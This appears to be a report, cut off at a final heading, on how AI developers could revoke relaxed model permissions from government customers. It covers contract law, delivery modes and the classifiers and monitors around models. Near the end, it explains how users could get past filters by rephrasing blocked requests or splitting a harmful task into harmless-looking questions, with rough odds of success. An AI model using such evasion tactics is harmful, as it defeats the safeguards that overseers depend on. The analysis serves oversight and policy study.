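# Revoking relaxed model permissions after delivery to government customers

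## What is relaxed, how it is delivered and what revoking it means

Companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train their commercial models to refuse certain requests. They also forbid other uses in a usage policy, the contractual list of what a customer may not do with the model. A model meant for the general public may decline to take apart a piece of malware or to work with a document marked secret. Some government agencies do such work lawfully every day, and several developers have given them models or terms that allow more. A relaxation is any change that lets a government customer obtain behaviour that the developer's commercial model refuses or its usage policy forbids. Revocation is the developer's withdrawal of a relaxation after delivery.

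The best-documented relaxed model is Claude Gov, which Anthropic built for US national security agencies. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, says the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information". From late 2025 the US Department of War, as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, pressed Anthropic to accept an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose without further limits from the developer. Anthropic kept two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, and the department designated it a supply chain risk. A federal court in California struck down that designation in August 2026. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation, as the Associated Press reported in *Federal court says US government can label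 Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). That case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### Four places where a relaxation can sit

A developer can relax a model's restrictions by changing its usage policy, configuration, safety stack or weights. Which of these the developer changed determines what someone must alter to restore a refusal.

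A usage policy is a promise by the customer, so rewriting it changes what the customer may do but not how the model answers. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) allows the company to tailor its restrictions to an agency's public mission and legal authorities, for example by permitting foreign intelligence analysis, after weighing factors such as the safeguards against misuse and the degree of democratic oversight. The same page keeps the bans on weapons design and malicious cyber operations. However, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the Department of War had wider terms, which by January 2026 permitted offensive cyber operations and certain intelligence collection. The public page is therefore a poor guide to what a particular agency has obtained. The court called the department's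 usage policy "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing.

In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial model rather than Claude Gov. The model refused some of its prompts, even though the agency had a legitimate public mission. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to enable use that suited the agency's work.

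Configuration covers the settings that take effect at the moment of use. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that an application's builder places before every conversation. If it states that the users are malware analysts on a government network, a model trained to weigh such context will answer questions that it would refuse a stranger. Account permissions are enforced on the server and determine which models, tools and features a customer's login can reach. Both are easy to change, since the next conversation starts without the deleted line or the withdrawn feature. But the customer or a contractor often writes the system prompt, so the developer may not be able to delete it.

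The safety stack is the filters, classifiers and monitoring that run around a model and can block or record its use. A classifier is usually a smaller model that scores a prompt or an answer for signs of misuse, such as weapons work. If the score passes a threshold, the surrounding software stops the exchange. Relaxing the safety stack removes a barrier without changing the model, which may not have refused such requests in the first place. The District Court found that commercial Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, while Claude Gov has only a limited monitor. That monitor records a risk score for prompts but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot read the scores.

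Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a usable copy of them can run it. Fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, changes these numbers so that the model itself refuses less. A government variant is a model that a developer has trained or tuned in this way for government customers. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the filing that opened the California case, mentions a fine-tuned version of Claude for classified networks and describes Claude Gov as less prone to refuse requests that involve classified documents, military operations or threat analysis. The complaint is one party's account, but on this point it agrees with what Anthropic had already advertised to customers. No single weight corresponds to "cyber analysis", so nobody can delete that permission as they would delete a line from a system prompt.

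A developer can relax restrictions for one customer in several places at once. Claude Gov, for example, combines looser terms, a monitor that cannot block, and training to refuse less. If the developer later tightens the restrictions, a restored filter can stop requests that the relaxed weights would have answered, but changing the usage policy back has no effect unless the customer complies.

### Who holds the weights, controls the settings and sees the use

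Whether the developer can make any of these changes depends on how it delivered the model. The table shows what the developer can usually do in each delivery mode, though individual contracts vary.

| Delivery mode | Who holds the weights | Who controls the settings | Who sees the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted: the model runs on the developer's servers | The developer | The developer, apart from system prompts that the customer writes | The customer, and the developer as far as the contract allows |
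| Partner-hosted: it runs on the platform of a cloud provider or contractor | The developer keeps the original; a copy sits on the partner's platform | The partner and the customer; the developer mostly through the partner | The customer and perhaps the partner; the developer may receive totals |
| Air-gapped or on-premises: it runs on the customer's own system | The customer, or a contractor on its behalf | The customer | The customer |
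| Openly released weights | Anyone who downloads them | Each holder | Each holder |

A customer's software uses a hosted model through an API, sending requests to the developer's servers and receiving answers. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes something close to this for classified work, a cloud-only deployment with a safety stack that OpenAI runs and updates. The post does not name the owner of the servers, but this matters less for revocation than OpenAI's ability, by its own account, to change the classifiers.

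Partners hosted Claude for classified work. In February 2026 it was the only leading chatbot available on classified networks, through third-party providers, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*, which relays a Reuters report. In its complaint, Anthropic dates its partnerships with national security contractors to 2024 and cites one with Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, that brought Claude to government users on Amazon's cloud. Using an intermediary like this also limits what the developer can see. Under its commercial terms for Google's Vertex cloud platform, Anthropic (2024) would receive data on the volume of a customer's usage but not the customer's content. Those terms date from March 2024 and cover ordinary commercial customers, so the terms agencies signed may differ.

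Models in classified cloud regions don't fit neatly into one category in the table. A classified cloud region is a group of data centres that a commercial provider runs for secret work, separate from its public cloud. A model there is partner-hosted because the provider runs the machines, but it can resemble an air-gapped model because the developer may have no connection to it. The District Court found it undisputed that Anthropic has no access to Claude once the model is deployed in a national security system. The label "partner-hosted" therefore doesn't establish whether the developer can access the model.

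An on-premises model runs on the customer's own hardware, which may still have a network connection and could use it to fetch updates if the customer allows it. An air-gapped system has no connection to outside networks, so nothing enters or leaves without the operator's action.

When a developer openly publishes a model's weights for download, an agency can fine-tune the refusals away itself, and the developer may never find out. A licence can still forbid particular uses, but the developer has no customer account to close and no list of the copies.

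### What counts as revocation

A developer revokes a relaxation when it does at least one of three things after delivery: withdraws the right, restores the refusal, or ends access. People who say that a company can or cannot "pull" a model often mean different ones. "Kill switch" properly describes only ending access. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) repeated the term from a court filing in which the company denied having one. A developer without a kill switch may still be able to withdraw a right by letter.

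Each result can occur without the others. Suppose a health agency has a model that answers detailed questions about dangerous pathogens, and the commercial version refuses to answer them. The developer writes to the agency that it may no longer ask these questions. If the model runs on the agency's own servers, it will still answer them, even though the agency has lost the right to ask. If the developer instead leaves the contract alone and switches a pathogen classifier back on, the agency keeps its right to ask but gets refusals, and may have a claim for breach of contract.

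Access can end without any change in the customer's rights or in what the model refuses. This happened after President Trump ordered every federal agency on 27 February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Office of Personnel Management, which runs the federal civil service, blocked Claude at once, and the leadership of the Department of Homeland Security called for firewall blocks. Anthropic had not withdrawn any permissions, and the model would have answered as before if requests had reached it. This was not revocation in the sense used here, because the customers ended the access, not the developer.

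Selective revocation means withdrawing one relaxation while the rest of the service continues. Many standard remedies affect the whole service instead. An archived version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, lets the company throttle, suspend or terminate a violator's access to its products and services. A developer with no other remedy could not withdraw permission for malware analysis without also slowing or stopping the agency's translation and document review. Losing the whole service would disrupt an agency that has built the model into its daily work far more than losing one permission would, so a developer is likely to be more reluctant to use these remedies.

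### Five tests and a test case

Five questions make the routes to revocation comparable:

- Can the developer act alone? If a cloud partner must load the new setting, or the agency must approve a replacement model before anyone uses it, the developer can only ask.
- How fast does the change take effect? The clock runs from the developer's decision to the last answer that the model gives under the old relaxation. The government's own removal of Claude gives an idea of the range: the Office of Personnel Management cut access the same day, while the Department of War gave its components 180 days to take Anthropic's products out of their systems. Officials chose that deadline, so it is no measure of the technical minimum, but it does suggest how deeply a model can sit in a customer's work.
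- How selectively does it work? A good result removes the one permission and leaves neighbouring tasks alone, including lawful tasks that merely look similar.
- Does it reach every copy? An agency may run several installations and keep backups. Federal defence contractors also sell the government products with Claude built in, the District Court noted, and a notice to the agency does not necessarily touch those.
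- Can the developer verify the result? It needs some view of the model's use, or at least a chance to test the installed version. Totals of usage would not show whether the model still answers the forbidden question.

Whether the developer needs help, how long revocation takes and how narrow it can be all depend on the result the developer wants. The developer can withdraw a right by letter in a day, without anyone's help and as narrowly as it likes, but the model may keep giving the same answers.

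The test case for each route is hypothetical. A government agency uses a variant of the model for cyber analysis that the commercial model refuses to perform. The variant examines hostile code and identifies network weaknesses that an intruder could exploit. The agency also uses it to translate, summarise classified reports and plan. Six months after delivery, the developer decides to withdraw the permission for cyber analysis and keep everything else running. The agency has not breached the contract and would rather keep the permission, so the developer cannot count on its cooperation. The relaxation is in both the usage policy and the weights, and the delivery mode varies by route. The elements of this case are ordinary. In its statement of 26 February 2026, Anthropic listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the uses of Claude across the Department of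 War and other national security agencies.

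## Whether the developer may end or narrow the agreement

A developer can legally withdraw a permission from a government customer only if the contract allows it, and US government contracts rarely do. The government can end most of its contracts whenever it likes, but a company that wants to end a contract or take back part of what it sold usually needs the agency's agreement or has to wait until the contract expires.

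### Who may end a federal contract

Federal agencies make most of their purchases under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), a common rulebook with standard clauses. They usually buy software under FAR 52.212-4, the clause for commercial products and services. A government variant of a model may also qualify, because the FAR's definition includes some modified versions of commercial products. The administration has been rewriting the FAR since 2025. The FAR Council, which is responsible for the regulation, first issued model texts for agencies to use and then began turning them into formal rules, so the wording could still change. The version of 52.212-4 in the Department of Energy's *RFO Parts 12 and 52 Model Deviation Text* (2026) dates from November 2025.

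Under paragraph (l), the government may terminate the contract, "or any part hereof", for its own convenience without giving a reason, but the developer has no such power. The agency in the test case could, for example, drop the cyber analysis and keep the translation. When the government terminates, the contractor must stop work immediately and receives a share of the price for the work already done, plus reasonable charges that resulted from the termination.

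Paragraph (m) lets the government terminate for cause if the contractor defaults, breaks any term, or fails to give adequate assurances of future performance when the agency asks for them. Unless the problem is late delivery, the agency first sends a cure notice, which gives the contractor a chance to correct it. If the agency is later found to have lacked proper cause, the termination counts as one for convenience, which limits what the mistake costs the government. If a developer merely announces second thoughts about a permission, the agency could ask for assurances that it will keep supplying the model as agreed, and treat a refusal as grounds for termination.

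In *Brief of Petitioner*, Anthropic's lawyers, Mongan, Dunbar and colleagues (2026), listed both powers among the ordinary tools the Department of War could have used instead of designating the company a supply chain risk. They also listed stop-work orders and removing a subcontractor by agreement with the main contractor. The brief is one side's argument, but the powers it lists come from published regulations.

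FAR 52.212-4 lets the government terminate the contract for convenience but gives the developer no such right. Under paragraph (c), the terms can change only by written agreement of both parties. This protects the developer from an agency removing a usage restriction on its own, but it also makes a developer's letter withdrawing permission for cyber analysis only a proposal until the agency signs it.

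If the developer believes that the agency is using the model in a way the contract forbids, paragraph (e) requires the dispute to follow the procedure in the Contract Disputes Act of 1978. The developer submits a claim to the contracting officer, who manages the contract for the agency. If the officer rejects it, the developer can appeal to a board of contract appeals or to the Court of Federal Claims. Until the dispute is over, the contractor must "proceed diligently with performance". FAR 52.233-1, the general disputes clause, imposes the same duty, and the rewritten 52.212-4 still incorporates that clause. The EPA, the federal environmental agency, quoted the duty in a 2021 notice about commercial licence terms. Courts have excused contractors from continuing after a serious breach by the government, such as a long failure to pay, but a contractor that stops work and then loses the dispute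 is in default.

A developer can negotiate some terms before signing. Agencies may adapt 52.212-4 to customary commercial practice, except for a few paragraphs that implement statutes. The disputes paragraph is one of these exceptions, so an agency can't remove the duty to keep performing during a dispute. Agencies may adapt the paragraphs on changes and termination, so a developer can ask for a right to end the agreement, or to withdraw a named permission after a notice period.

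It matters where the parties write this down, because 52.212-4 ranks the parts of a contract in case they conflict. The schedule of supplies and services comes first. Addenda rank above the clause's ordinary paragraphs, and attached documents rank below them. If a developer attaches its usage policy as an exhibit, with a line reserving the right to change it at any time, the requirement of written agreement would probably override that line. The same line in an addendum would be much more likely to prevail.

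### GSA's rule against revoking rights

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that many other agencies order from. In August 2025, Anthropic and GSA announced an agreement to deliver Claude Gov to the executive, legislative and judicial branches, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted. GSA adds its own paragraphs to the FAR's commercial clause. Under one of them, a supplier may not act alone to "revoke, terminate or suspend" rights it has granted to the government unless the contract permits it. If the supplier thinks the agency is in breach, it must bring a claim and keep performing.

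Lawyers have long known this rule as GSAR 552.212-4(w), after the GSA Acquisition Regulation. It is in paragraph (w)(1)(iv) of GSA's *552.212-4 Contract Terms and Conditions* (2026), whose wording dates from January 2023. In *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, GSA's senior procurement executive, Koses (2026), approved a July 2026 rewrite that moves the rule to (v)(1)(iv) with almost the same wording. GSA's contracting staff could use the new text at once and must use it from 19 October 2026. For contracts already awarded, the contracting officer decides whether to adopt it, so both versions will be in force for some time. A parallel clause, 552.232-78, applies the rule to purchases outside the commercial procedures.

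Under GSA's terms, a contractor cannot make a material change to its terms and treat continued use as consent, as software companies routinely do when they update their usage policies. A change is material if it alters the government's rights or lowers the overall level of service. Withdrawing permission for cyber analysis alters the government's rights and probably lowers the level of service, so it would need a modification that both parties sign. Without one, the government can ignore the new terms. The developer usually cannot get a court order to stop a forbidden use either, because injunctions against the government are available only where a statute explicitly provides for them. If an audit shows that the agency has broken the licence, the developer may send a bill, which the agency can dispute.

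The rule makes no exception for urgent safety concerns. A developer that discovered dangerous misuse would have to keep serving the model unless it had negotiated a right to suspend service. The words "except as allowed by this contract" leave room for such a right, which is the most useful term a developer can ask for when selling through GSA.

### Other transaction agreements

The Department of War can avoid most of these rules by using an "other transaction" agreement, which Congress authorised for research, prototypes and some follow-on production. Because this is not legally a procurement contract, most of the FAR does not apply to it, and the Contract Disputes Act generally does not either. The parties negotiate their own terms on termination, disputes and intellectual property. One purpose of these agreements is to attract technology companies that would otherwise avoid government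 work.

Whether the developer can revoke permissions depends on its bargaining power, not on what the agreement is called. It could ask for the right to end the agreement on 60 days' notice, or to suspend one use while the parties talk. But the department could insist on terms stricter than those in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR).

At least two of the large AI awards of 2025 took this form. The department described OpenAI's June award, worth up to $200 million, as a prototype other transaction agreement. Anthropic used the same term in July when it announced its own two-year award, also worth up to $200 million. The companies have not published the termination terms, but in practice the department could end such an arrangement. It cancelled Anthropic's award after the dispute over usage limits, according to Mongan and colleagues.

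That agreement may not have governed the classified models. The department had been using Claude Gov through partner platforms since March 2025, four months before the award.

### Contracts through a partner

The District Court found that Anthropic's only role in deploying models on the department's systems is to provide the model, either to the department or to a prime contractor, the company that holds the main contract with the agency. When a prime contractor is involved, it has one contract with the agency and another with the developer. The department's platform partners agreed to Anthropic's special usage policy for this work.

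A developer that sells through a prime contractor can have more contractual freedom to end or narrow the agreement than one that sells directly to the agency. Ordinary commercial law governs its contract with the prime contractor, and software companies often reserve the right to change their terms or suspend a service on notice. A developer that used such a right might not breach any contract. However, the prime contractor would still owe the agency what it had promised, and the agency could hold it in default. Prime contractors therefore commonly ask their suppliers to accept matching obligations, known as flow-down terms. A developer that has accepted these terms has little more freedom than if it had sold to the agency directly.

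GSA's rule against revocation can also bind a developer that sells through a reseller. The rule, in clause 552.232-78, applies to any agreement "proposed or supplied by any person or entity other than the Government" when a federal agency is the end user. If the agency has to accept the developer's licence to use the model, the rule becomes part of that licence, even if a reseller took the order. It is less clear whether the rule covers a private agreement only between the developer and a cloud company.

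As a subcontractor, the developer normally can't bring its own claim against the government under the Contract Disputes Act, so it depends on the partner to enforce the usage policy. The partner may prefer not to raise a violation with a valuable customer. Even questioning a use can draw a complaint from the government. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned a use that its terms with the prime contractor clearly permitted. His complaint rested on a remark by an Anthropic executive to a software vendor. Michael identified no attempt to stop the use, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department that the company had no objection to it.

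### The "any lawful use" clause and the known agreements

On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum instructing his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The instruction is well documented because the District Court quoted the memorandum, but the memorandum doesn't show what each company later signed. The department had begun demanding this of Anthropic the previous autumn, as part of plans to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its own AI platform. The demand also covered use by contractors and subcontractors.

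An "any lawful use" clause makes it much harder to revoke permission for a single activity. If a contract lists the permitted activities one by one, the parties can delete one of them. An "any lawful use" clause doesn't list cyber analysis separately, so the developer would have to add a new restriction, which the agency would have to sign.

OpenAI and Google have both accepted versions of the clause. OpenAI published excerpts from its February 2026 agreement and described the rest in its own words. Google's terms are known only from the press. The Information reported them first, and Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal but exits $100 million drone swarm* and Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* repeated its report. A source also confirmed to Axios that the deal covers "all lawful use".

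| Subject | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | "All lawful purposes", with limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons (contract text that the company published) | "Any lawful government purpose" (press) |
| Filters and other safeguards | The company keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack (company's description) | The company must help adjust settings and filters at the government's request (press) |
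| Influence on operations | Cleared OpenAI staff stay "in the loop" (company's description) | No right to "veto lawful government operational decision-making" (press, quoting the contract) |
| Ending the agreement | The company could terminate if the government breaks the terms (company's description) | Not reported |

OpenAI's position looks stronger, but the company described the terms that matter most for revocation instead of quoting them. The published clauses mention "well-established safety and oversight protocols" but do not specify who controls the classifiers. If the contract gives OpenAI full discretion, the company could tighten a filter without breaching the contract, even if the filter blocked a lawful request. If that discretion appears only in the company's blog post, the government could object by citing the permission for all lawful purposes.

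The same caution applies to termination. OpenAI wrote, "As with any contract, we could terminate it if the counterparty violates the terms." That is generally true of ordinary commercial contracts, but under the FAR's commercial terms a contractor with a complaint normally files a claim and keeps working. OpenAI may have negotiated better terms. Either way, a right to terminate for breach doesn't help a developer whose customer has kept to the agreement.

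OpenAI also says that later changes in law or policy can't loosen the limits, because the contract refers to the rules as they stand today. The published text only partly supports this. It gives the date of the department's directive on autonomous weapons, which suggests a fixed version, but elsewhere it refers to "applicable law", which could include future law.

The agreement has already been narrowed lawfully. On 2 March, two days after its announcement, OpenAI published additional language barring the department from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the services without a new agreement. Both sides consented to the change while the deal was days old and under heavy public criticism. A developer might find the agency less willing six months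 later, when staff have come to rely on the permission.

Google's reported terms leave it less room to narrow the agreement. If the company restored a filter that the government had asked it to loosen, the government could ask again, and Google would have to help. The contract's two restrictions reportedly say that the system "should not" be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. Axios reported that Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called this "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". His remark carries some weight because he was publicly criticising his own employer, but nobody outside can check his reading without the full contract.

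### GSA's proposed AI clause

GSA tried to bring similar terms to civilian agencies. On 6 March 2026 it circulated a draft clause for its main catalogue of contracts that would give the government an "irrevocable, royalty-free, non-exclusive license" to use an AI system for any lawful government purpose. According to the text quoted in Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause* (2026), the licence would last for the duration of the contract, so "irrevocable" meant only that the supplier couldn't withdraw it before the contract ended.

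That word alone would have changed little, since GSA's existing terms already forbid suppliers from revoking rights unilaterally. But the draft also included a rule that an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's discretionary policies, as quoted in Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026). A developer that restored a refusal would then have broken the contract even if it had left the written permissions unchanged. The clause would also have taken precedence over conflicting commercial terms.

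The obligations would also have extended down the supply chain. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-employee company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have to certify that the AI developer behind its tool complied with the whole clause, even though it had bought access to the model through a standard click-through agreement it couldn't negotiate. The company would also be responsible if the developer later tightened a filter.

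Industry objected strongly to the unlimited licence, among other things, according to Kramarczyk and Robbins's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* (2026). GSA published a revised clause, numbered 552.239-7001, on 17 June 2026. The revision pulls back from the unlimited licence and requires written notice and a chance to cure before termination for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The clause was still a proposal on 3 August, the date of the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). Even if GSA drops the unlimited licence for good, its commercial terms still contain the general rule against revoking rights.

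### Project Nimbus

Project Nimbus, under which Google and Amazon have provided cloud services to the Israeli government since 2021, is the best-known contract outside the United States that takes away a supplier's power to suspend service. In October 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported, based on leaked documents from Israel's finance ministry, that the two companies may not suspend or withdraw the government's access, even if its use of the technology breaches their terms of service. Google has publicly maintained that the ministries using Nimbus agree to follow its terms of service and acceptable use policy.

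Both accounts can be true. A customer can promise to obey a usage policy while the supplier promises never to cut the customer off for breaking it. The supplier would then have a complaint but could not act on it without breaching the contract. Google and Amazon run the cloud platforms, so they would presumably be technically able to end access, but under the reported terms they gave up the right to do so.

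GSA's standard terms come close to this result, since they also require a supplier to keep serving a customer it believes is in breach. However, the supplier can pursue its claim through a formal process, and the parties can agree on exceptions in the contract.

### Compelled supply

Even if a developer has the right to end an agreement, the government may not accept its departure. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth met Amodei and other Anthropic representatives and gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". He said he would designate the company a supply chain risk if it refused. He warned that the department might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide its services without the restrictions. This account comes from an Anthropic executive who attended the meeting, and the District Court treated it as undisputed.

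The Defense Production Act of 1950 allows the president to require companies to accept national defence orders and fill them before other work. It is much less clear that the act would let the government demand a product on terms the company has never offered. The Commerce Department's rules for such orders ordinarily allow a supplier to reject one if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something it doesn't supply. Mongan and colleagues maintain that Anthropic has never offered any customer a model without a usage policy, so the company could have argued that the policy was a regular term of sale. The government could have replied that the same rules let the Commerce Department direct otherwise. No court had to decide, because Hegseth chose the supply chain designation instead.

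The government might have an easier case under the act against a developer that revokes permissions than it had against Anthropic. The department wanted Anthropic to remove limits that had always been there. In the test case, the developer has already supplied cyber analysis for six months, so it could hardly claim that it doesn't offer the service.

When Hegseth announced the designation on 27 February, he declared that Anthropic would continue to provide its services for up to six months while the department moved to another supplier. An hour earlier, President Trump had told the company to be helpful during the phase-out or face "major civil and criminal consequences". Neither man cited a law in his post that required Anthropic to keep serving the department. Anthropic had no reason to test whether such an obligation existed, since Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move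 off Claude. Still, officials may demand a transition period when a developer withdraws a permission, whether or not the contract provides for one.

### Withdrawing one permission in mid-term

In the test case, the developer wants to withdraw permission for cyber analysis six months after delivery, and the agency has done nothing wrong. If the agency bought the variant directly on the FAR's commercial terms, the developer may not withdraw the permission unless the contract reserves that right or the agency signs a modification. The permission is part of what the agency bought, so a letter alone would not change the agency's rights. If the purchase went through GSA, the rule against unilateral revocation explicitly prevents the developer from withdrawing the permission on its own.

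The developer could offer something in return for the agency's signature, such as a lower price or a newer model. It could also wait until the term ends and decline to offer the permission again, since GSA's terms don't allow automatic renewal. But many federal contracts contain options that let the agency extend the term on its own, in which case the wait may last several years.

Under an other transaction agreement, whether the developer may end or narrow the agreement depends entirely on the terms the parties wrote. If the developer sold through a partner, it may be able to lawfully withdraw the permission from the partner and leave the partner to deal with the agency, but only if it kept that right in its contract with the partner. It could lose the partnership by doing so.

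A developer that runs the model on its own servers could also restore the refusal without the right to do so and accept the consequences. The agency could terminate the contract for cause and claim damages. The Department of Energy's text requires contracting officers to report such terminations to a federal database of contractor performance, which other agencies consult when they choose suppliers. A large company might be able to bear the damages on one contract but not the effect on its other government business.

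## Changing the settings of a hosted model

A developer that runs a model on its own servers processes every request the customer sends, so it can withdraw some relaxations within minutes without the customer's help. It can fully undo a loosened filter or an extra account permission. But if the developer trained the model to refuse less, it can only use settings to block requests before they reach that model or send them to a stricter one.

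### The path of a request

Suppose an analyst at a government agency uploads a suspicious program and asks how an intruder could use it to break into a network. The agency's software sends the question to the developer's servers with a key that identifies the agency's account.

The server first checks which models and features the account may use. Relaxed permissions at this step are stored in the developer's account database, and the developer revokes them by changing the account's entry. Developers can divide these permissions finely. OpenAI's Daybreak programme, for example, gives approved security teams models and settings that refuse less. It began in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber. Under OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), users qualify based on their identity and must still follow the usage policy.

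OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals for defensive work in some general-purpose models, while Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI trained specially for cyber work. After OpenAI approves an organisation, the customer's administrator must still switch the permission on for a particular project or group of staff. API requests must also specify the relaxed treatment. OpenAI can therefore withdraw its approval from the organisation, or the customer can switch off the permission for one team, while ordinary use continues. Daybreak serves security teams in general, and a classified deployment may have less precise controls.

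The server then combines the analyst's question with the system prompt. The relaxation may be a line in that prompt that identifies the users as malware analysts. If the developer wrote the prompt, it can delete the line. If the agency wrote it, the developer can add a higher-ranking instruction, for example to decline exploit development. The model might not follow that instruction reliably, especially if the developer trained it to help with such work.

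Next, an input filter scores the request for signs of misuse. The developer can relax the filter by raising the score at which it blocks a request, exempting the account, or switching off a category such as malware. Restoring the old setting undoes any of these changes. OpenAI tells Daybreak customers that its system-level controls may slow a request or send it to a fallback model instead of blocking it.

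If the relaxation is in the model's weights, the developer has no setting to revert when the model produces an answer and can only choose which model receives the request.

An output filter then scores the answer, which can catch a dangerous reply to an innocent-looking question. The developer relaxes and restores this filter the same way as the input filter. Many services display an answer while the model is still writing it, so the filter may cut it off only after the analyst has read part of it.

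Finally, the service may log the request, the answer and the filters' scores. Reducing logging doesn't change what the model answers, so it isn't a relaxation, but customers with sensitive data often want both reduced logging and relaxed permissions. A developer that turns logging back on will see only the requests made after that.

### How soon a change takes effect

The server can check the settings for every request, so a change can apply from the next request. In practice, the change takes a little time to reach all the servers. OpenAI tells Daybreak customers to allow up to about 15 minutes after changing an API project and about 10 minutes after changing staff permissions. Those figures are for setting up access, but withdrawing it probably takes about as long.

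Pinned model versions can take much longer to change. A customer can request a model by an alias, which always leads to whichever version the developer currently recommends, or by the name of one fixed version, called a snapshot. OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* lists an alias ending in "latest" that leads to GPT-5.6-Cyber by default. OpenAI could put a stricter model behind that alias without the customer changing its software. A customer that has pinned a snapshot, perhaps because it tested that version before approving it, keeps the same model until the developer withdraws it. OpenAI will remove the older GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027, almost six months after its successor came out. The developer can still tighten the filters on a pinned model, because they run outside it.

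The change can also take effect late when the model is running as an agent, carrying out a long task in many steps. Each step is usually a new request, so the server could enforce the new setting at the next step. But if the service checks permissions only when a session starts, the old permission lasts until the session ends, which may be hours later. Even if the service checks at every step, the developer may prefer to wait, because an agent that loses its permission halfway through testing a network could leave altered files or open connections behind.

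The developer may also have promised to give notice before making a change. OpenAI, for example, reserves the right to stop offering particular models to a customer without data retention, but only after telling the customer in writing. Notice gives an agency time to reorganise its work, but it also gives a customer that is misusing the model time to finish what it is doing.

A cloud partner that controls a model's settings can act quickly if it wants to. The General Services Administration (GSA) had that control over USAi, an AI platform it ran for agencies. When President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, GSA immediately suspended every Anthropic model on USAi, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

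Some partners resell the permission inside their own products, which makes it harder to change for a single customer. OpenAI lets approved partners build Daybreak models into security products and managed services. To withdraw the permission from one agency using such a product, OpenAI would need the partner to separate that agency's requests from everyone else's. Otherwise, it could only cut off the partner and all its customers.

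### Filters in front of a relaxed model

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) offers a rare comparison between relaxing a model's filters and relaxing the model itself. It reports how often OpenAI's models completed requests for advanced cyber work, such as bypassing a login or chaining several software flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6-Cyber is a version of the general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol that was trained further, partly to refuse less.

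| Model and access | What OpenAI had relaxed | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard access | Nothing | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | The filters | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | The model's training (earlier version) | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | The model's training | 95.0% |

Removing the filters raised the completion rate by only half a percentage point, because Sol still refused almost every request. A developer that put a filter in front of GPT-5.6-Cyber would depend on it to block nearly all the requests that Sol refuses on its own. OpenAI did not report testing this arrangement, so its figures don't show how many requests would get through. The figures also come from an internal evaluation of unusually risky requests, and the filters may matter much more for everyday malware analysis.

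Sending the customer's cyber requests to Sol would be more dependable, and on this evaluation it would cut the completion rate from 95.0% to 1.5%. The customer might not lose much on tasks that both models accept. Sol even did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber at finding and reporting a vulnerability in a codebase, which OpenAI attributed to the specialised model sometimes writing shorter, less detailed reports.

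Filters miss requests that look harmless individually. An analyst could ask separate questions about a network protocol, a piece of code that fails to run and how a program handles memory, then combine the answers into an attack. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions, such as when users probe the safeguards repeatedly, coordinate across accounts or disguise a threat as routine research.

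Filters also block legitimate work, because attackers and defenders often make the same requests. OpenAI gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone repairing the software or someone planning to break into it. The company says its standard filters sometimes block legitimate defence, and it tells even approved Daybreak customers to contact support if a clearly defensive request fails.

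Suppose an agency sends 10,000 requests a day, 200 of them for the cyber analysis that the developer wants to stop. A filter that catches 95% of those 200 and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest would let 10 through and block 98 legitimate requests. About a third of blocked requests would then be mistakes. Staff could also rephrase a blocked request. If each new wording had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 14 attempts would pass is slightly better than even. The developer could make the filter stricter, but it would then block more of the agency's other work.

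### Logs, zero retention and classified regions

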